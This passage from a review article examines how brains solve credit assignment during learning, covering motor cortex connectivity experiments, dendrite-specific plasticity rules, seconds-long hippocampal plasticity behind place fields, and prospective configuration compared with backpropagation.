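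The mice learned within minutes. Over the first 40 trials, the chosen neuron's average response roughly doubled, while most neurons around it changed little. After each session, the researchers used light to activate 100 groups of ten neurons in turn, about 20 times each, and measured how other neurons responded. They compared the results on consecutive days to see which neurons had gained or lost influence over which others.

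To interpret the comparison, they trained recurrent networks on the task with backpropagation. In some networks, only the connections within the motor cortex could change, and in others, only the inputs from other areas could. Both kinds learned the task, and in both the activity of only a few neurons changed much, so recordings of activity alone could not have distinguished the two kinds. But pairs of neurons whose activity became more correlated also gained influence over each other only when the local connections changed.

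The mice showed the local pattern. The measurements were noisy and the correlation was weak, about 0.06 across some 82,000 pairings of a stimulated group with another neuron, but it was statistically clear. It shows that some of the learning took place within the motor cortex, but doesn't rule out changes elsewhere.

Daie and colleagues found that, as the mice learned, connections changed mainly among neurons that were already active before the trial began. They had expected learning to strengthen connections between neurons active just before the reward, when the spout was moving, but found no sign of this. In a simple model, stronger connections among the neurons active before the trial could raise the chosen neuron's activity later.

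The experiment does not identify the signal that directed the changes. Daie and colleagues suggest that the brain may assign credit to the preparatory neurons because changing them has a large effect on everything that follows. Or these neurons may be more plastic, perhaps because they have better access to chemicals such as dopamine. Stimulating a group of neurons with light measures its influence on another neuron by every route, including indirect ones, so the measured connections are not individual synapses.

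### Different rules in one neuron

Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, imaged single synapses on pyramidal neurons in the upper layers of the cortex while mice learned. Synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, were more likely to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, while those on the apical dendrites were more likely to strengthen if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. When the researchers blocked the neuron's firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical synapses were unaffected.

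The basal rule is close to what Donald Hebb proposed, but the apical rule doesn't depend on whether the neuron fires. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* says the finding surprised the researchers, since neuroscientists had generally assumed that a neuron follows one set of rules. Takaki Komiyama, the senior author, thinks the finding changes how researchers should understand credit assignment, because different parts of one neuron can carry out different computations.

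The result complicates theories of optimisation but does not refute them. The gradient has a separate entry for every synapse, and the same rule need not produce all of them. Two rules could each approximate part of the gradient. But a modeller who fitted a single rule to the whole neuron would average two different processes and describe neither accurately.

The basal rule may also contain a teaching signal, although it appears not to. If feedback to a neuron changes how it fires, a synapse that responds only to its own activity and the neuron's firing also responds to the feedback. Contrastive learning relies on this. A synapse that looks Hebbian can therefore be part of a network that learns from errors. To find out whether it is, experimenters would have to track the synapses and the feedback in the same animals. The apical finding is a stronger constraint, because many dendritic theories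 treat apical input as the signal that instructs the basal synapses, and they now need to explain how apical synapses change without the neuron's output.

### Place fields that appear in a single lap

A rule discovered in the hippocampus is further from Hebb's. It gives place cells their place fields, the locations where they fire. Researchers recorded from inside previously silent neurons in an area called CA1 while mice ran on a treadmill that simulated a track. Sometimes a neuron had a plateau potential, a long-lasting electrical event that starts in its dendrites, and on later laps it fired around the place where this had happened. One such event could be enough. Researchers could also trigger a plateau potential by injecting current, which gave the neuron a place field at a location they chose.

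The inputs that strengthened had been active up to several seconds before the plateau, when the neuron was not firing. That is about a hundred times longer than the usual window for Hebbian plasticity. If the window really lasts a few seconds, a faster mouse covers more ground within it, so its new place field should be wider. Each extra centimetre per second widened the field by about 2.5 centimetres, which implies a window of a couple of seconds or more. With a window of milliseconds, running speed would have made almost no difference.

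They then reproduced the effect in slices of hippocampus, where they could set the timing. Five pairings of a weak input with a plateau roughly tripled the connection's strength when the two coincided. The connection still strengthened when the input came nearly four seconds before the plateau or more than two seconds after it. A drug that blocks one type of glutamate receptor removed 84% of the strengthening when the input came three-quarters of a second before the plateau.

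Other researchers have filled in parts of the mechanism, which neuroscientists call behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity. Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, used light to activate single CA1 neurons when mice reached chosen places in a virtual environment, and the neurons came to represent those places. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, studied the enzyme CaMKII, whose activity outlasts the event that starts it. They thought the enzyme might hold the trace of an earlier input for seconds. In mice with a mutation that speeds up the enzyme's signalling, plasticity was severely impaired.

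The rule also seems to operate during ordinary learning. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent neurons acquired place fields in a single lap, after an average of about 23 laps without them. The study attributes the changes to the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus.

The dopamine model assumed that the brain keeps representing the light until the juice comes, so that the right connections are active when the error arrives. Under this rule, the brain does not need that representation for short delays if each synapse can keep a trace of its own activity for seconds. An animal that finds something important can strengthen the inputs that were active on the way there.

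This learning rule fits less well with gradient descent. The argument that any rule that improves performance must, in some sense, follow the gradient holds for small steps, and tripling a connection's strength in five pairings is not obviously a small step. This isn't decisive, because one neuron's new field may still be a small change for a hippocampus with many neurons. More important, nobody in these experiments had to specify what the rule optimises. A new place field makes a neuron respond to a place, but whether that improves anything depends on where the plateau happens and what the animal needs to do there. The researchers speculate that surprises, rewards and punishments make plateaus more likely. If so, the plateau would be a kind of teaching signal, because it would specify when a neuron should change, but unlike an error, it would not show whether the change was an improvement.

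### Activity that settles before synapses change

The theories so far assume that an error changes the synapses, which in turn changes the neurons' activity. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes the reverse order. When the outcome arrives, activity across the network first shifts to a pattern that would have predicted it, and the synapses then change to make that pattern more likely next time. This process, called prospective configuration, occurs naturally in predictive coding networks, where the hidden units settle to a compromise before the weights change. Earlier theorists had mostly treated the shift in activity as a nuisance and tried to keep it small so that the network would stay close to backpropagation.

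Song and colleagues use the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but does not hear the water, perhaps because its ear is injured. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

A network with one hidden unit shows the difference. Suppose all its weights are 1, so when the bear sees the river (input 1), the hidden activity is 1 and the predictions for the sound and the smell are both 1. The correct outputs are 0 and 1. The smell prediction has no error, so backpropagation leaves its weight unchanged. It lowers the weight for the sound and the weight from the river to the hidden unit by equal amounts. If both fall by 0.1, the sound prediction falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the smell prediction falls to 0.9, although it was already correct.

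In a predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles to the value that minimises the total squared error, which is 2/3. At that value the predicted smell is too weak, so the network corrects that error too. With the step size chosen so that the weight from the river again falls by 0.1, the weight for the sound falls to about 0.87 and the weight for the smell rises to about 1.07. The next prediction is 0.78 for the sound and 0.96 for the smell, so the bear has unlearned more of the sound and kept more of the smell.

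In simulations, this advantage grew with the depth of the network. Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the network had to update after every example, learn tasks one after another, or adapt when the task changed. Animals face these conditions more often than artificial networks do.

The evidence from brains and behaviour is weaker and comes from earlier experiments that Song and colleagues simulated. In one, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it sideways, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, a single trial combined the red background with the "blue" force. People then behaved differently on the next blue trial, as if the force had reminded them of the blue context. Prospective configuration reproduces this because the force activates the hidden unit for the blue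 context, whose connections can then change. With backpropagation in the same small network, that unit stays inactive and its connections don't change.

Another experiment used fMRI to scan people as they chose between two options, one of which was more likely to be rewarded. After an unrewarded choice, a signal related to expected reward rose if the person switched to the other option, which suggests that they had learned about both options from one unrewarded choice. Again, the network with prospective configuration reproduced the result, but the one with backpropagation did not.

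Song and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each learning rule, so their simulations are a fair test of the two rules in the small networks they chose. They are a less fair test of what backpropagation can do, because a network with feedback connections and memory, trained with backpropagation, could also learn to infer the context from the force as part of its ordinary activity. Bayesian models had already explained these data without specifying any synaptic rule. The data therefore support the claim that people infer the situation before they learn from it, but support the claim about synapses only indirectly.

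The difference between the two theories is also a matter of degree. Song and colleagues note that if the synapses change after the first few steps of settling, a predictive coding network does the same as backpropagation. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model in which one adjustable number sets how strongly errors push the neurons' activity. Low values give something like backpropagation, and high values give something closer to learning from a target. This suggests measuring how far neurons' activity moves, after the outcome, towards the activity they will have once the animal has learned. Researchers could check this in a brain-computer interface, where they know which neurons' activity should rise and which should fall.

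### How much of learning the experiments explain

None of the experiments supplies all four things that an explanation of learning has to name:

| Evidence | Synapses | Signal | Source of the signal | Why performance improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine (Schultz and colleagues) | Candidates only, mainly in the striatum | Reward error, much the same for all cells | Midbrain neurons, but the source of their predictions is uncertain | Clear in the model |
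| MIT brain-computer interface | Not measured | Opposite signals for the two groups of neurons | Unknown | The signals have the right sign |
| Frontal cortex dendrites | Not measured | Activity linked to corrections, role untested | Unknown | Not shown |
| Motor cortex connections (Daie and colleagues) | Influence between neurons, not single synapses | Not identified | Unknown | Plausible in a model |
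| Apical and basal dendrites (Wright and colleagues) | Single synapses in known places | Activity of the neuron or of nearby synapses | The neuron and its inputs | Not shown |
| Place fields | Inputs to CA1 neurons | Plateau potential | Partly traced, to the entorhinal cortex | Not shown |

Work on place fields meets the mechanistic requirements best. Researchers know which synapses strengthen, can trigger the change at will, and have identified some of the molecules involved. This work is weakest on what the changes are for, which is the central question in the optimisation framework. The MIT experiment could show that the signal points in a useful direction because the researchers defined what was useful, but it leaves out the synapses.

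Combining methods could in principle fill the gaps. Daie's group measured connections using an interface that fixes the role of one neuron, and Harnett's group measured dendritic signals using an interface that fixes the roles of several. Taking both measurements in the same mice would show whether the neurons that receive an "increase" signal are the ones whose inputs strengthen. Even then, an answer for one brain area may not hold for another, because the hippocampus, striatum and cortex may use different signals, chemicals and dendritic compartments.

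### Did the theory suggest the experiments?

Since theorists can describe almost any learning as optimisation, it matters whether they asked for the experiment beforehand.

Most of the dopamine recordings that Schultz and colleagues explained were made between 1986 and 1993, and the experimenters did not need an equation to make them. But the equation already existed, and Sutton and Barto had based it partly on how animals learn to predict. It did more than describe the recordings, because it reduced a puzzling list of responses to a single quantity and predicted responses nobody had yet looked for.

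The brain-computer interface studies owe more to theory. The idea that each neuron has its own error comes from machine learning. Recognising such an error requires knowing each neuron's effect on the result, so Harnett's group built their task around that. Physiologists working only from the known properties of synapses would have had little reason to design it. The motor cortex study has a similar origin. It came out of the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics' *Credit Assignment During Learning* project, which began in 2024 and is named after the credit assignment problem, and Timothy Lillicrap and Claudia Clopath co-wrote both the study and the 2019 framework. Theory also shaped the analysis, since trained networks showed which measurement would distinguish local learning from learning elsewhere.

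But the theory was better at suggesting questions than at predicting answers. It did not lead Daie and colleagues to expect that the changes would be concentrated in neurons active before the trial. Researchers discovered the seconds-long plasticity of the hippocampus by recording neurons as they acquired place fields, and only afterwards pointed out that it resembles rules theorists had proposed. Attempts to fit the new results into the theory have so far had the same limitation. *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026) presents a theory inspired by deep learning, in which feedback from other cortical areas controls bursts of firing through the dendrites. It accounts for neuron-specific dendritic errors and for changes in inhibitory cells during learning, but researchers had already found the errors. A better test is its prediction that inhibitory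 cells limit how many independent error signals the feedback can carry.
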